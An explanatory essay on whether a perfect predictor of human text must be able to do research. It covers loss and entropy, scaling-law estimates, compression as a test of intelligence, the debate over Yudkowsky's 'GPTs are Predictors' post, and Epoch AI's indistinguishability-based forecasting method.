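# Whether perfect prediction of human text implies the ability to do research

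## What is being predicted, and what "implies" could mean

A language model is a computer program that estimates what comes next in a text. To build systems such as ChatGPT and Claude, a developer first collects trillions of words, most of them written by people, and adjusts the program until it predicts them well. The text includes scientific papers, computer code and mathematical proofs. One argument holds that a program that predicted scientific writing perfectly would have to be able to do science, because to predict the next line of a proof, or the outcome that a paper is about to report, it would need to work out the proof or the outcome for itself. Critics answer that papers leave out most of the work that led to their results, that much of science requires physical work with instruments, and that a program that predicts human writers should end up about as good as they are. Much of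 the disagreement depends on the words "perfect" and "implies", each of which people use in more than one sense.

### Tokens and loss

Language models read and write text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words. Next-token prediction means assigning a probability to every possible next token, given the text so far. Multiplying the probabilities assigned to each token that appears in a text gives the probability of the whole text, which is why *Express Your Doubts* (2025) defines a language model as a probability distribution over strings of words.

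A model reading the sentence "The drug lowered blood pressure in mice" might give the following probabilities to the tokens after "The". The figures are invented, and are round numbers to keep the arithmetic easy.

| Next token | Probability the model gave it | Cost in bits |
|---|---|---|
| drug | 1/128 | 7 |
| lowered | 1/32 | 5 |
| blood | 1/2 | 1 |
| pressure | 0.97 | 0.04 |
| in | 1/4 | 2 |
| mice | 1/4 | 2 |
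| . | 1/2 | 1 |

The loss on each token is minus the logarithm of the probability the model gave it. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and each halving of the probability adds one bit. The seven losses add up to 18.04 bits, and their average, 2.58 bits per token, is the model's loss on the sentence. Many papers use natural logarithms, which turn the same loss into 1.79 nats. Perplexity is 2 raised to the loss in bits. Here it is about 6, so the model's average uncertainty was equivalent to a choice among six equally likely tokens. Confident mistakes increase the loss sharply. If the model had given "lowered" a probability of one in a million, the loss on that word alone would have been about 20 bits.

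"Pressure" adds almost nothing to the loss, because anyone who knows English expects it after "blood". "Lowered", the word that states the finding, adds five bits.

Developers call training on this measure pretraining. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) describes how the developer starts with a network with random settings, has it predict a piece of text, computes the loss, and shifts the settings slightly so that the real text would have been more probable. The developer repeats the last three steps until the result is a base model, a model trained only to predict text. Chat products receive further training, including reinforcement learning, which rewards outputs that score well. The argument about perfect prediction concerns the base model.

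The loss specifies what the model must do but not how it does it. Astral Codex Ten's *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* compares training with evolution. Selection for survival and reproduction shaped the human brain, but a person doing a sum is thinking about the sum. Saying that a model "only predicts the next token" therefore doesn't settle whether it does research.

### The part of the loss that training cannot remove

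Write p for the true probabilities of the next token in some context and q for the model's. The expected loss then splits exactly in two:

H(p, q) = H(p) + KL(p‖q)

H(p, q) is the cross-entropy, another name for the expected loss. H(p) is the entropy of the text, which is the loss that would remain if the model's probabilities were exactly right. KL(p‖q), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the extra loss from having the wrong probabilities. It is never negative and is zero only when q equals p.

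Suppose that after "The drug lowered blood pressure in" the true probabilities are 1/2 for "mice", 1/4 for "rats" and 1/4 for "patients". The entropy is 1.5 bits. The model in the table gave "mice" 1/4. If it also gives "rats" 1/4 and "patients" 1/2, its expected loss is 1.75 bits. Better training can remove the extra 0.25 bits, but no change to the model can remove the other 1.5. *Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (Henighan, Kaplan and colleagues, 2020) calls the first part the reducible loss and the second the irreducible loss.

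For real text, the best-known estimate of their sizes comes from Hoffmann and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*. They trained several hundred models of different sizes on different amounts of text and fitted a curve to the results:

loss = 1.69 + 406.4 / N^0.34 + 410.7 / D^0.28

N is the number of parameters (adjustable settings) in the model, and D is the number of training tokens. The constant, 1.69 nats per token, is the paper's estimate of the irreducible loss. The paper's own 2022 model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, which makes the other two terms add up to about 0.25 nats. If the fit is right, about seven-eighths of Chinchilla's loss was irreducible, and a perfect predictor would improve on it by only about 0.25 nats per token on average. An average over all text can hide large gaps on rare kinds of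 text.

The 1.69 figure is less certain than its two decimal places make it look, because it is an extrapolation for one collection of text and one way of splitting it into tokens. Two years earlier, Henighan and colleagues examined results from the largest language models of the time and reported that they could not get any meaningful estimate of the entropy of language.

### Two meanings of "perfect"

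"Perfect prediction" might mean giving the best probabilities that the context allows, so that the reducible loss is zero. It might also mean knowing every token in advance, so that the whole loss is zero. For most text, only the first meaning is coherent. For example, the words "The drug lowered blood pressure in" don't determine what follows, and the author could have phrased the sentence another way. *Information-Theoretic Foundations for Neural Scaling Laws* (2024) likewise notes that even an omniscient predictor, which knows exactly how the data arise, cannot reach zero loss. The first meaning is also the one that makes the argument worth discussing, and a predictor that is perfect in this sense will often give a low probability to the token that actually comes next.

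Models have come close to perfect prediction on very small images. Henighan and colleagues found that models with a billion parameters came within a few nats per image of the irreducible loss on photographs shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels. Each image has 192 colour values, and the irreducible loss was about 3.1 nats per value, so roughly 600 nats per image remained unpredictable to a nearly perfect predictor.

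Some text can be predicted with certainty. *Human Knowledge Compression Contest*, from the Hutter Prize for compressing Wikipedia, gives the example of a thousand digits starting 14159. They look random, and a reader who treats them as random can do no better than one chance in ten on the next digit, but a reader who recognises the decimals of π can calculate it. "What the context allows" thus includes whatever anyone could work out from the context, with no limit on time or effort. The argument about research relies on this, since a theorem, like a digit of π, follows from things already on the page. Including everything that could be worked out also makes the standard extremely demanding. Mahoney (2009), in *Rationale for a Large Text Compression Benchmark*, gives the example of a billion zero bytes encrypted with the key "foobar". The file has a very short description, but it looks like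 noise to anyone without the key. To predict it, a program would have to guess the key or break the cipher.

The floor also depends on the information the predictor is given. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) notes that the entropy is a property of the data, not the model, and that seeing more of the preceding text never raises it. A predictor given the laboratory notebook has a lower floor on the results section than one given only the title, and each could be perfect by reaching its own floor.

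It is harder to say what p means for a text that is written only once. In *Three Approaches to the Quantitative Definition of Information*, Andrei Kolmogorov (1968) accepted the idea of entropy for congratulatory telegrams, which people send in bulk, so one can count how often each message occurs. But he questioned whether it was reasonable to place *War and Peace* in a set of "possible novels" and give that set a probability distribution. A paper announcing a discovery is much more like the novel, because it too is written only once.

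Theorists usually avoid this difficulty by assuming a fixed distribution. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) treats documents as independent draws from one, though it notes that the real distribution changes over time. Mahoney points out that no two people would agree on the probability of every string, and that one person's probabilities change as they learn and forget. Kolmogorov proposed dropping the imaginary set of novels and measuring a text by the length of the shortest program that prints it. He also proved that no general procedure can compute this length.

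Another repair is to take a Bayesian view and define p as what an ideal reasoner would believe, given a stated body of information. This version suits the question about research best, because anyone making the argument must say what the predictor knows at the start. However, while researchers can check a model's probabilities against thousands of papers taken together, no test could show that its probabilities for one particular paper were the best possible.

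### Prediction as a test of intelligence

The idea that predicting text takes understanding is older than language models. Claude Shannon (1951), in *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English*, had people guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, telling them the right letter after each miss. In one run the subject got 89 of 129 letters right at the first guess. The misses came mostly at the beginnings of words, where the sentence could still go several ways. In another test the subject saw the previous 100 letters and guessed the next one at the first attempt in 80 cases out of 100. From such counts Shannon put the entropy of English at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter. He mentioned in passing that scientific writing was somewhat harder to guess than ordinary literary prose. (When Kolmogorov's colleagues in Moscow repeated the game, one of them guessed so well that the others suggested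 he was in telepathic contact with the authors.)

Shannon also saw that a predictor can be used as a compressor. If the guesser had an exact twin, we could send the twin only the corrections, and the twin could reconstruct the rest. Modern compressors do this with probabilities. A token with probability p takes −log₂ p bits to store, so a model's total loss on a file, in bits, is the ideal length of the compressed file (He 2026, *tufazip*).

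*Text Compression as a Test for Artificial Intelligence* (Mahoney, 1999) proposed using this connection to measure machine intelligence. Filling the gap in "Roses are ___" seems to take the same knowledge of the world as answering "What are roses?", and compression gives an exact score, unlike a conversation with a judge. The best program Mahoney tried needed 1.86 bits per character on *Alice in Wonderland*, which was much worse than Shannon's human guessers. The Hutter Prize has paid for better compression of Wikipedia since 2006. To illustrate the reasoning, its organisers deleted twelve words from an encyclopedia passage on markup languages. Pattern matching is enough to restore a few of them, and a grasp of English is enough for several more, but the rest are easy only for a reader who knows the subject.

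People have misread scores of this kind before. In July 2007 Baldrson, a contributor to the news site Slashdot, announced in *Text Compressor 1% Away From AI Threshold* that a prize entry at 1.319 bits per character was within one per cent of human performance, by which he meant the top of Shannon's range. In 2026 a researcher named He compressed a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105.39 megabytes, or 0.84 bits per byte, with a network of 163 million parameters, which is tiny by current standards. That score is well past Baldrson's threshold, yet the network is just a good compressor. The same researcher calls compression of a single file a limited measure of intelligence. The comparison with people was also loose, because Shannon's subjects guessed among 26 letters and a space, while Wikipedia files are full of formatting codes. A program can also beat people on average by predicting spelling,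 stock phrases and formatting well, while missing the few words that took thought.

Modern pretraining is the same exercise at a much larger scale. Greene used an open model with 14 billion parameters to compress news articles written after its release to 0.60 bits per byte, compared with 3.03 for the common program gzip. James Joyce's *Finnegans Wake* still took 1.87. *Perplexity and Intelligence*, by OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki (2026), describes most other AI methods as ways of harnessing the intelligence that comes from training a compressor. Pachocki also published OpenAI's loss figures to help track that intelligence.

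### Three questions in one

Research takes several skills. In the case of the blood-pressure drug, somebody has to decide that the question is worth asking, form a hypothesis about why the drug might work, choose the doses and the control group, run the experiment, and then judge whether the readings fell because of the drug or because the mice had grown used to being handled. A system can have some of these skills without the others. Epoch AI's *About FrontierMath* describes a collection of unsolved problems for which mathematicians decide which problems matter and how much, and AI systems try to solve them. Solving these problems is real research, and Epoch AI counted significant autonomous contributions by AI to mathematics by July 2026. But this success is little evidence that a system can choose questions, and no evidence that it can run experiments.

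With the terms fixed, the claim that perfect prediction implies research ability breaks up into three separate questions.

"Implies" is meant here in the logical sense. The question is whether a perfect predictor of human text must be able to do research, or whether something could assign the best probabilities to research writing without that ability. Nobody has such a predictor, so the evidence has to come from argument and mathematics. *Thinking about the brain* (2002) grants that an accurate model of the distribution of texts could pass some sort of Turing test, and treats it as a harder question whether the model would contain any notion of meaning.

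People may not be able to get research out of a predictor by asking it questions, because it answers with what people would be likely to write. Mahoney calculates the probability of answer a to question q as the probability of the text "q followed by a" divided by the probability of q alone. If the text so far is "Here is my proof of" followed by a famous open conjecture, the most likely continuation may well be a crank's, because cranks write many of the pages that begin like that. A predictor could be able to find a correct proof and still output the bad one, since the bad one is the better prediction.

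Whether research ability appears as real models approach perfect prediction is an empirical question, which the logical question doesn't settle. A perfect predictor might have research ability that depends on the last thousandth of a nat, which no real model will ever reach. Or useful research ability might appear long before that, perhaps with help from reinforcement learning. No theory has so far predicted when it will appear. When OpenAI's loss figures came out in November 2026, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky commented that nobody on Earth had predicted which capabilities would appear at which level of loss (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*).

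## The argument that predicting research writing requires modelling the research

The case for saying that a perfect predictor must be able to do research starts from the fact that text has causes. A chemist writes "the solution turned blue" because it did. Proponents reason roughly as follows:

1. Something causes every piece of text to read as it does. The causes include what the writer knew, how the writer reasoned, and the events the writer was describing.
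2. To predict text better, a program needs a better model of those causes.
3. For the results section of a paper, the causes include what happened in the experiment. For a proof, they include the reasoning that leads to the theorem.
4. A program that predicted research writing perfectly would therefore need a model of the research good enough to work out results and proofs for itself.

A "model" in this list is any internal representation that can be used to make the predictions, just as weather software contains a model of the atmosphere. Few people dispute step 1. Most of the disagreement is about step 2, because a program might get better at predicting text by learning patterns in the wording without representing what caused it. Step 3 has a less obvious difficulty, which concerns experiments.

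### Text as a projection of the world

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and its chief scientist when it trained GPT-3 and GPT-4, gave the best-known version of the argument. When Greenberg (2022), in *What, if anything, do AIs understand?*, asked him how prediction is connected to understanding, Sutskever gave the example of a mystery novel. On the last page, the detective is about to announce who committed the crime, and the next word is a name. A reader who paid close attention might have narrowed it down to two or three people. If the novel has eight suspects, a guess spread evenly over all of them has a loss of three bits, and a guess spread evenly over two suspects, one of them the culprit, has a loss of one bit. The loss on that word therefore roughly measures how much of the plot the predictor followed. Sutskever added that "understanding" is a nebulous concept, whereas anyone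 can measure how well a network predicts.

In March 2023 he repeated the example to Jensen Huang, NVIDIA's chief executive. According to the transcript, *OpenAI Chief Scientist Dr Ilya Sutskever* (2023), he said that a network trained to predict the next word learns "some representation of the process that produced the text", and that the text is "a projection of the world". NVIDIA's own report of the conversation, *AI Opener*, quotes nearly the same words. Sutskever told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel that predicting a token well means understanding "the underlying reality that led to the creation of that token". Soon afterwards, Eliezer Yudkowsky credited him with a more memorable version, in which text is the shadow of the processes that cause it.

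Sutskever had some evidence from a small network that OpenAI researchers trained, before the GPT series, to predict the next character in Amazon reviews. A single unit inside the network tracked whether the review was favourable. The reviewer's opinion is one of the causes of the words in a review, so a program that tracks it predicts the words better. Sutskever also pointed out that models trained only on text learn that red is more like orange than like blue. He said that information about the visible world leaks into text slowly, and that a model trained on trillions of words can learn a lot of it.

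A mystery novel suits the argument better than most research does, because the novelist has included enough clues to give a careful reader a fair chance of solving it. A scientist about to run an experiment can't assume that the published work is enough to predict the result.

### Why a line can be easy to write and hard to predict

Yudkowsky (2023), in *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, used a series of examples to argue against the common assumption that a program trained on human writing can become no smarter than the people who wrote it. The clearest example is a list on the internet in which each line gives the product of two primes, followed by the two primes.

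Suppose that the list uses only two-digit primes and puts the smaller one first, and that one line reads "2491, 47, 53". The writer picked 47 and 53 and did one multiplication to get 2491. To predict what comes after 2491, the predictor could try dividing it by 2, 3, 5, 7 and so on, which would take fifteen divisions to reach 47. The gap becomes enormous with larger numbers. A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but the encryption scheme RSA relies on nobody having a practical way to recover the primes from a product that long.

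A predictor that can't factor the number can still do better than guessing blindly:

| What the predictor uses | Primes still possible after "2491," | Loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| The list contains only two-digit primes | 21 | 4.4 |
| Also the rough size of 2491 | 6 | 2.6 |
| The factors of 2491 | 1 | 0 |

In the second row, the larger prime is at most 97, so the smaller one must be at least 26. The smaller prime must also be below the square root of 2491, which is just under 50, so only 29, 31, 37, 41, 43 and 47 fit. These figures treat the remaining primes as equally likely.

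An imitator has a much easier job than a predictor because it only has to produce text typical of a person. It can pick 31 and 73, multiply them, and write "2263, 31, 73", and no reader could tell the line from a real one. *Testing Transformer Learnability on the Arithmetic Sequence of Rooted Trees* (2025) reports an experiment that shows imitation without prediction. The text was a mathematical sequence written as strings of brackets. A hidden Markov model, a fairly simple statistical model, reproduced the frequencies of the strings well but predicted their order only about as well as chance.

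The imitator has an advantage only if it can write the line from the start. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, commented under Yudkowsky's post that completing a given text in a way that looks human is even harder than predicting it. An imitator given "2491," must also factor the number to finish the line convincingly.

Yudkowsky's example of hashes works the same way. A hash function turns a piece of text into a short string of characters. Anyone can compute it, but it is designed so that nobody can reverse it. A person can in seconds make a web page that lists hashes, each followed by its original text, but a program would have to crack the hash function to predict that page.

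Both examples depend on the order of the text. If the line read "47, 53, 2491", the predictor would only have to multiply. Tom Shlomi, another commenter, argued that ordinary texts often describe an outcome before the events that led to it, so a predictor has to work backwards from effects to causes. Scientific papers do this too, since they usually state the finding in the abstract. Once a predictor has the abstract, much of the results section is easy to predict. The hard part is predicting the few words that first state the finding, before the paper has described the experiment in any detail.

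### Which examples resemble research

Yudkowsky's list also includes results sections, news stories, human errors, and text that somebody polished for days. These don't all support the argument equally.

The number 2491 determines the next two numbers, so a perfect predictor would be certain of them. Proofs are similar, although the author chooses among valid proofs and ways of wording them. A program could confidently predict the decisive step of a new proof only by finding that step, or at least a short list that includes it. Step 3 of the argument is therefore well supported for mathematics.

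Experiments are different because existing knowledge usually doesn't determine their results. If the best possible estimate beforehand is that a drug has a 70% chance of lowering blood pressure, a perfect predictor also gives 70%. A perfect predictor of results sections would therefore match the judgement of an extraordinarily good scientist before the experiment. That would be very valuable for deciding what to test, but it could not replace the test. The same holds for Yudkowsky's example of news stories, where he suggests that perhaps no human could foresee what happens next.

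The example about errors is weaker than it looks. Yudkowsky argues that models learn to predict human mistakes but need not be prone to them, just as an actress can play the mistakes of somebody she knows well without being as error-prone herself. Suppose a pupil always forgets to carry, and so adds 47 and 38 to get 75. A program could predict this answer by combining correct addition with a rule for the pupil's habit. But Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher who wrote a long reply to the post, pointed out that the simplest way to predict a systematic error is often to run the process that produced it. A program that adds without carrying predicts this pupil perfectly and cannot add correctly. It would need correct addition only to predict other pupils and the textbook as well. Kulveit added that random slips are more like lottery numbers, which are unpredictable.

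A mathematician may spend a month on false starts before finding the next line of a proof, but a model has only one pass through its layers to predict each token. Yudkowsky estimated that this pass takes perhaps 200 serial steps in GPT-4. A network that could do the month's work in one pass would achieve a lower loss, but whether any network of fixed depth could do so is a question for complexity theory.

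### Whether the task is "harder than being a human"

Yudkowsky concluded from these examples that the task GPTs train on is harder than being an actual human, and he called this "naked mathematical truth". Commenters argued about this claim more than about any of the examples.

Kulveit, writing the day after the post appeared, accepted that the difficulty of predicting internet text does not stop at human intelligence, but he called the comparison with being a human wrong. He argued that part of what human brains do is predict their sensory input. Doing this perfectly would require understanding everything in the observable universe that anyone can understand, which makes the task as boundless as predicting text perfectly. He gave the example of a friend who analysed data from the Large Hadron Collider for the discovery of the Higgs boson. That work required a human brain to model the combined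 output of a vast number of particle collisions, filtered through detectors and computers.

On this view, a task is only hard or easy relative to a standard of performance. Predicting the internet almost perfectly is harder than predicting the light that reaches your retina well enough to get through the day, but this compares an extreme standard with a modest one. Christiano similarly objected that reaching GPT-4's loss at GPT-4's task is probably much easier than reaching human level at the human task.

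In the discussion under *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, Yudkowsky explained that he meant being an actual human is not enough to solve GPT's task. Another commenter read the disputed sentence as saying that the task leaves room for improvement beyond human ability, as most tasks do, including chess and calculating digits of π. Yudkowsky confirmed this reading.

A later reviewer asked whether the post was a motte-and-bailey, in which someone advances a bold claim but retreats to a safer one when challenged. The safe claim was that humans can't solve GPT's task, and the bold claim was that this task is harder than being a human. The reviewer thought the bold claim was false because being human has no upper limit either. The reviewer also noted that by 2024 the question had little practical importance, because developers no longer trained models only on human text.

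Kulveit seems right about the original sentence, but the claim in Yudkowsky's clarification is enough for the argument about research, because it answers the objection that human authors set an upper limit on what a predictor could gain by learning.

### What training rewards and what it finds

Even if text prediction sets no upper limit on a model's ability, that does not show that any real model will approach perfect prediction. Christiano illustrated this with a version of rock-paper-scissors in which you see your opponent's move in advance, but encrypted with RSA. Playing perfectly would require breaking the encryption, so in one sense the game is harder than proving Fermat's last theorem, but a program could win a third of its games by playing at random. Similarly, a model could predict the list of primes with a loss of 2.6 bits per line without ever learning to factor anything.

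One defender answered that the critics had misread the post, which was about the direction in which training pushes a model. On this reading, the examples show that training keeps pushing towards greater ability past the human level. Kulveit agreed with that broad conclusion but insisted that we can infer very little about what a system will learn from what a loss function would reward. People would gain a lot by predicting lottery numbers, and some try, but nobody has learned to. A system with limited computing power has to use it where each unit of computation reduces the loss most. Yudkowsky had imagined a mind that hears somebody make up the nonsense words "Morvelkainen bloombla ringa" and assigns a 20% chance to the next word being "mongo". Kulveit replied that a mind able to do this would be an incomprehensible god, and that a merely very intelligent system wouldn't waste effort on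 such strings.

Christiano also distinguished two ways prediction and intelligence might be connected. A model might think well in order to predict what people write, or by predicting what people write. His test was to ask a model for the outcome of a news story, then ask it to predict a person reasoning step by step about it. If the second method gives better answers, part of the model's ability comes from copying useful steps of human thought, which lead the model to correct conclusions for the same reason they lead people there.

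The argument about perfect prediction concerns only the thinking a model does in order to predict. Christiano accepted that a model close to perfect prediction would have to be intelligent in this way and would have little use for copying human reasoning steps. But he expected AI to transform the world well before models got that close. If so, the first systems to do useful research may owe much of their ability to reasoning that people wrote down, and their success would be weak evidence about perfect prediction.

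### Whether shallow patterns could be enough

The six candidates for the first factor of 2491 show how step 2 can fail. Knowing the rough size of the numbers reduces the loss from 4.4 bits to 2.6 without any factoring. Research writing offers many similar shortcuts. Suppose, with invented figures, that nine in ten papers on new blood-pressure drugs report that the drug worked, because failures are less likely to be published. A program that uses only this rate can predict success with a probability of 0.9, and its expected loss on the outcome is 0.47 bits, compared with 1 bit for a prediction at even odds. If the program also uses enough pharmacology to sort the drugs into two equal groups, one with a 98% chance of a reported success and the other with an 82% chance, its expected loss falls to 0.41 bits. The pharmacology therefore reduces the loss by only 0.06 bits, after the publication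 rate has already reduced it by 0.53.

The best-known statement of this doubt is *Climbing towards NLU* (natural-language understanding), in which the linguists Bender and Koller (2020) argued that a system trained only on the form of language "has a priori no way to learn meaning". They defined meaning as the relation between a piece of language and what the speaker intends to communicate by it.

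In Bender and Koller's main thought experiment, two people stranded on separate islands send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands, but it is excellent at spotting patterns, and it eventually predicts one person's replies well enough to cut the cable and take that person's place. It handles small talk well. Then the other islander writes that a bear is attacking and asks how to make a weapon out of sticks. The octopus doesn't know what a bear or a stick is, so it can't give useful advice.

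The octopus predicts well but not perfectly. If the person it replaced would have suggested something sensible, then the octopus's failure to understand is also a failure to predict, and it counts as reducible loss. The story therefore does little to weaken the claim about perfect prediction. But it is a serious objection to inferring research ability from a good average score, because messages about bears are so much rarer than small talk that failing on them barely affects the average.

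Bender and Koller's thesis is also about meaning, and research may not require meaning in their sense. A correct proof is useful to mathematics whether or not the program that produced it understands anyone's communicative intent. The octopus story has turned out to be a poor prediction of which tasks AI systems would fail at, since current systems give competent practical advice and prove new theorems. But those systems are not a clean test of the thesis, because developers train them on images and with reinforcement learning as well as on text.

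Small cases show more directly what a predictor learns. Astral Codex Ten describes how Anthropic researchers studied the way their model Claude predicts where a line of text will break. The network represents the number of characters in the current line and compares it with the line width. It does this using spirals in six dimensions, which a person would be unlikely to think of, but it is recognisably a model of what causes line breaks.

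*Predictive Statistics Shape Emergent World Representations of Grid Walkers* (2026) examines a case where the best possible prediction is known exactly. A walker moves at random on a grid but must reach a fixed point after a set number of steps. On a straight line, a walker three squares to the left of the target with five steps left must take four steps right and one left, so the probability that the next step is to the right is 4/5. The best prediction depends only on the walker's position relative to the target and the number of steps left. Networks of the kind used in most language models formed a representation of this state that could be read directly as a map. Recurrent networks also reached the lowest possible loss, but without isolating such a map as a separate stage. In this task, perfect prediction required the networks to use the relative position and the number of steps left,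 but did not determine how they organised that information.

Predictions can also be very accurate when the model behind them is wrong. In *Learning Abstractions*, LeCun and Manyika (2026) discuss scientific models that predict accurately without explaining anything. LeCun gives the example of the planets, whose paths people could predict quite well centuries ago, although some planets seemed to go backwards for part of the year. Once astronomers treated the Earth as another planet going round the Sun, the reason for the backward motion became obvious. Someone who wanted only to predict positions in the sky had limited reason to switch models. But the older model failed on other observations, such as the full set of phases of Venus that Galileo saw through a telescope, and a perfect predictor of astronomical writing would have to get those right too.

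*The Limits of Next-Token Predictors Have Been Greatly Exaggerated*, a restatement of the argument from mid-2026, accepts that models learn shallow patterns first. Its main example, from Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, is of doctors recording what happens to patients with an unknown disease. They might write that a bat farmer arrived with a cough and later developed a fever. They don't need a theory of the disease to write this. A weak model will predict "fever" because the word often appears near "cough". The post argues that to keep improving, a model must eventually form a theory of the disease that lets it predict which patients will get a fever and which medicine will help. The post also compares how old and current models answer when asked how many faces each half has if a cube is cut in half. Llama, an old model, answered three, which is half of six, while current models answer correctly.

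The argument depends heavily on the word "eventually". The case notes might contain too little information to support a theory, in which case even a perfect predictor could only give probabilities. Nobody can say in general how low the loss must get before the shortcuts stop working. According to *Learning Representations through Token Prediction* (2026), it is still not fully understood why token prediction produces broadly useful representations.

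*One-Step Next-Latent Prediction Is Not a World Model* (2026) stresses that each training step scores a single prediction, while writing a paragraph means making many in a row, each based on the model's own earlier output. Even a very good predictor's small errors can build up along the way. A perfect predictor avoids this problem because its probabilities for whole texts are also correct.

Step 2 does not follow by logic alone, even for a perfect predictor, because a giant table listing the best probabilities for every possible context would predict perfectly without modelling anything. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10^94 possible contexts of twenty tokens, and only about 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Nobody could store such a table, and whoever filled it in would have to work out all the answers first. A program small enough to exist has to calculate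 most of its predictions when it needs them, and for an unfamiliar line in the list of primes, that means factoring the number.

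## Whether papers indistinguishable from researchers' papers would show research ability

It is hard to tell what happens inside a predictor, so some researchers have looked only at what it writes. If nobody could tell a model's papers from researchers' papers, that alone might show that the model could do research. At Epoch AI, Barnett and Besiroglu (2023) developed a quantitative version of this idea, called the Direct Approach, in *Scaling transformative autoregressive models*.

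Barnett and Besiroglu's premise is that "indistinguishability implies competence". The same intuition lies behind Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine passes if a questioner can't tell its typed answers from a person's. Their example is a chess program. Suppose a grandmaster needs to see 250 moves, on average, to tell the program's play from another grandmaster's. Most games end before then, so the program is probably about as good as a grandmaster. In a blog post about the method, *A proposed method for forecasting transformative AI*, Barnett argues that if the model were less competent than the people it imitates, a judge could use its defects to tell the two apart.

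### How much text a judge needs

An ideal judge would know both the researchers' and the model's probabilities for every token. The judge starts at even odds between a human author and the model, and updates after each token. In the earlier example, the researchers' probabilities after "The drug lowered blood pressure in" were 1/2 for "mice", 1/4 for "rats" and 1/4 for "patients", while the model gave 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. If the next word is "mice", the odds double in favour of a human author. If it is "patients", they double in favour of the model, and if it is "rats", they stay the same.

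Using logarithms, the judge can add the evidence instead of multiplying it. "Mice" adds ln 2, or 0.69 nats, and "patients" subtracts the same amount. If a researcher wrote the text, "mice" comes up half the time and "patients" a quarter of the time, so the average gain is 0.69/2 − 0.69/4 = 0.17 nats. This is the KL divergence, calculated earlier as 0.25 bits. So the reducible loss equals the average evidence an ideal judge gets from each token of human text.

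To be 99% confident, the judge needs odds of 99 to 1, which is a log-odds of ln 99, or about 4.6. The number of tokens needed is roughly the log-odds divided by the KL divergence per token. A judge who stops at 99% confidence is wrong 1% of the time, which lowers the average log-odds from 4.6 to 0.98 × 4.6 = 4.5. If the KL divergence, or reducible loss, is 0.001 nats per token, the judge needs about 4.5 / 0.001 = 4,500 tokens on average.

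Human judges are slower than an ideal judge. Barnett and Besiroglu model this by dividing the evidence from each token by a "slowdown" factor, which on average has the same effect as the judge noticing only a fraction of it. A judge 50 times slower than the ideal needs about 225,000 tokens.

For comparison, Epoch AI's *direct approach interactive model* puts a typical paper at 5,600 tokens, based on an average length of 8.4 pages.

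| Reducible loss (nats per token) | Tokens for an ideal judge | Tokens for a judge 50 times slower | The slower judge's tokens, in papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 (roughly Chinchilla's) | 18 | 900 | 0.2 |
| 0.01 | 450 | 22,500 | 4 |
| 0.001 | 4,500 | 225,000 | 40 |
| 0.0001 | 45,000 | 2,250,000 | 400 |

At a reducible loss of 0.001 nats, the ideal judge typically decides before the end of one paper, and the slower judge needs about 40 papers. A perfect predictor has no reducible loss, so even the ideal judge would get no evidence about whether the predictor or a researcher wrote the papers, however many it read.

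### How far to trust the numbers

Barnett and Besiroglu present the method as an upper bound on the training a competent model would need. A program can play superb Go in a style nobody would mistake for a human's, so competence doesn't require indistinguishability. The forecaster Nuño Sempere, in *Review of Epoch’s Scaling transformative autoregressive models*, called the approach elegant and described indistinguishability as a sufficient but not necessary condition. The bound may also be very loose. If the curve that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted still held at a remaining gap of 0.001 nats, split evenly between its two terms, reaching that gap would take about three million times Chinchilla's parameters and nearly a billion times its training text. Barnett acknowledged that the true requirement might be so far below the bound that the method would be "fairly useless".

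The length of text over which a model must remain indistinguishable from a researcher is also a guess. Barnett and Besiroglu call choosing it "extremely speculative". Epoch AI polled its own staff and arrived at a range of 2,000 to 222,000 tokens. *Now THIS is forecasting*, an explanation of the method by the research group Convergence Analysis, suggests that a model might have to fool the judge over more than one paper. A commenter on Barnett's post argued that the equations that describe nature are short but finding them requires keeping a great deal in mind, so the length of a finished text may be a poor measure of the length of the thinking behind it.

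The slowdown factor also came from a poll. The median answer was 53, and the 15th and 85th percentiles were about 10 and 290. Barnett and Besiroglu proposed measuring the factor by showing volunteers a text one word at a time and paying them for quick, well-calibrated judgments about who wrote it. Expert readers can miss obvious evidence. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) reports that at least 53 of the 5,290 papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, contained fabricated citations that reviewers missed.

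Sempere doubted that people are simply slow. A judge who knew about the slowdown could correct for it, and people probably also mistakenly take evidence for one side as evidence for the other. He also worried about models that are nearly indistinguishable from people but occasionally make a revealing error, as image generators did when they drew hands badly.

This second worry arises because a model can have a low loss and still be easy for the judge to detect. Suppose a model writes exactly as researchers do, except that one token in a thousand is a word no researcher would ever use there. The model still gives each genuine token 99.9% of the probability it should have, so this fault adds only about 0.001 nats to the loss. But a judge reading the model's own text will meet one of these words after about 1,000 tokens and immediately know that a model wrote it. The 4,500 tokens in the calculation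 are the amount the judge needs to recognise human text. The amount needed to recognise the model's text depends on KL(q‖p), which swaps the two distributions and can't be worked out from the training loss. The two divergences are guaranteed to be equal only when the loss is zero.

The published curves also can't show whether a model is within 0.001 nats of the irreducible loss. According to Convergence Analysis, when Epoch AI researchers refitted the Chinchilla data in 2024, they estimated that loss at 1.82 nats instead of 1.69, or 1.89 with the outliers included. Even the smaller change, 0.13 nats, is 130 times the gap in the example.

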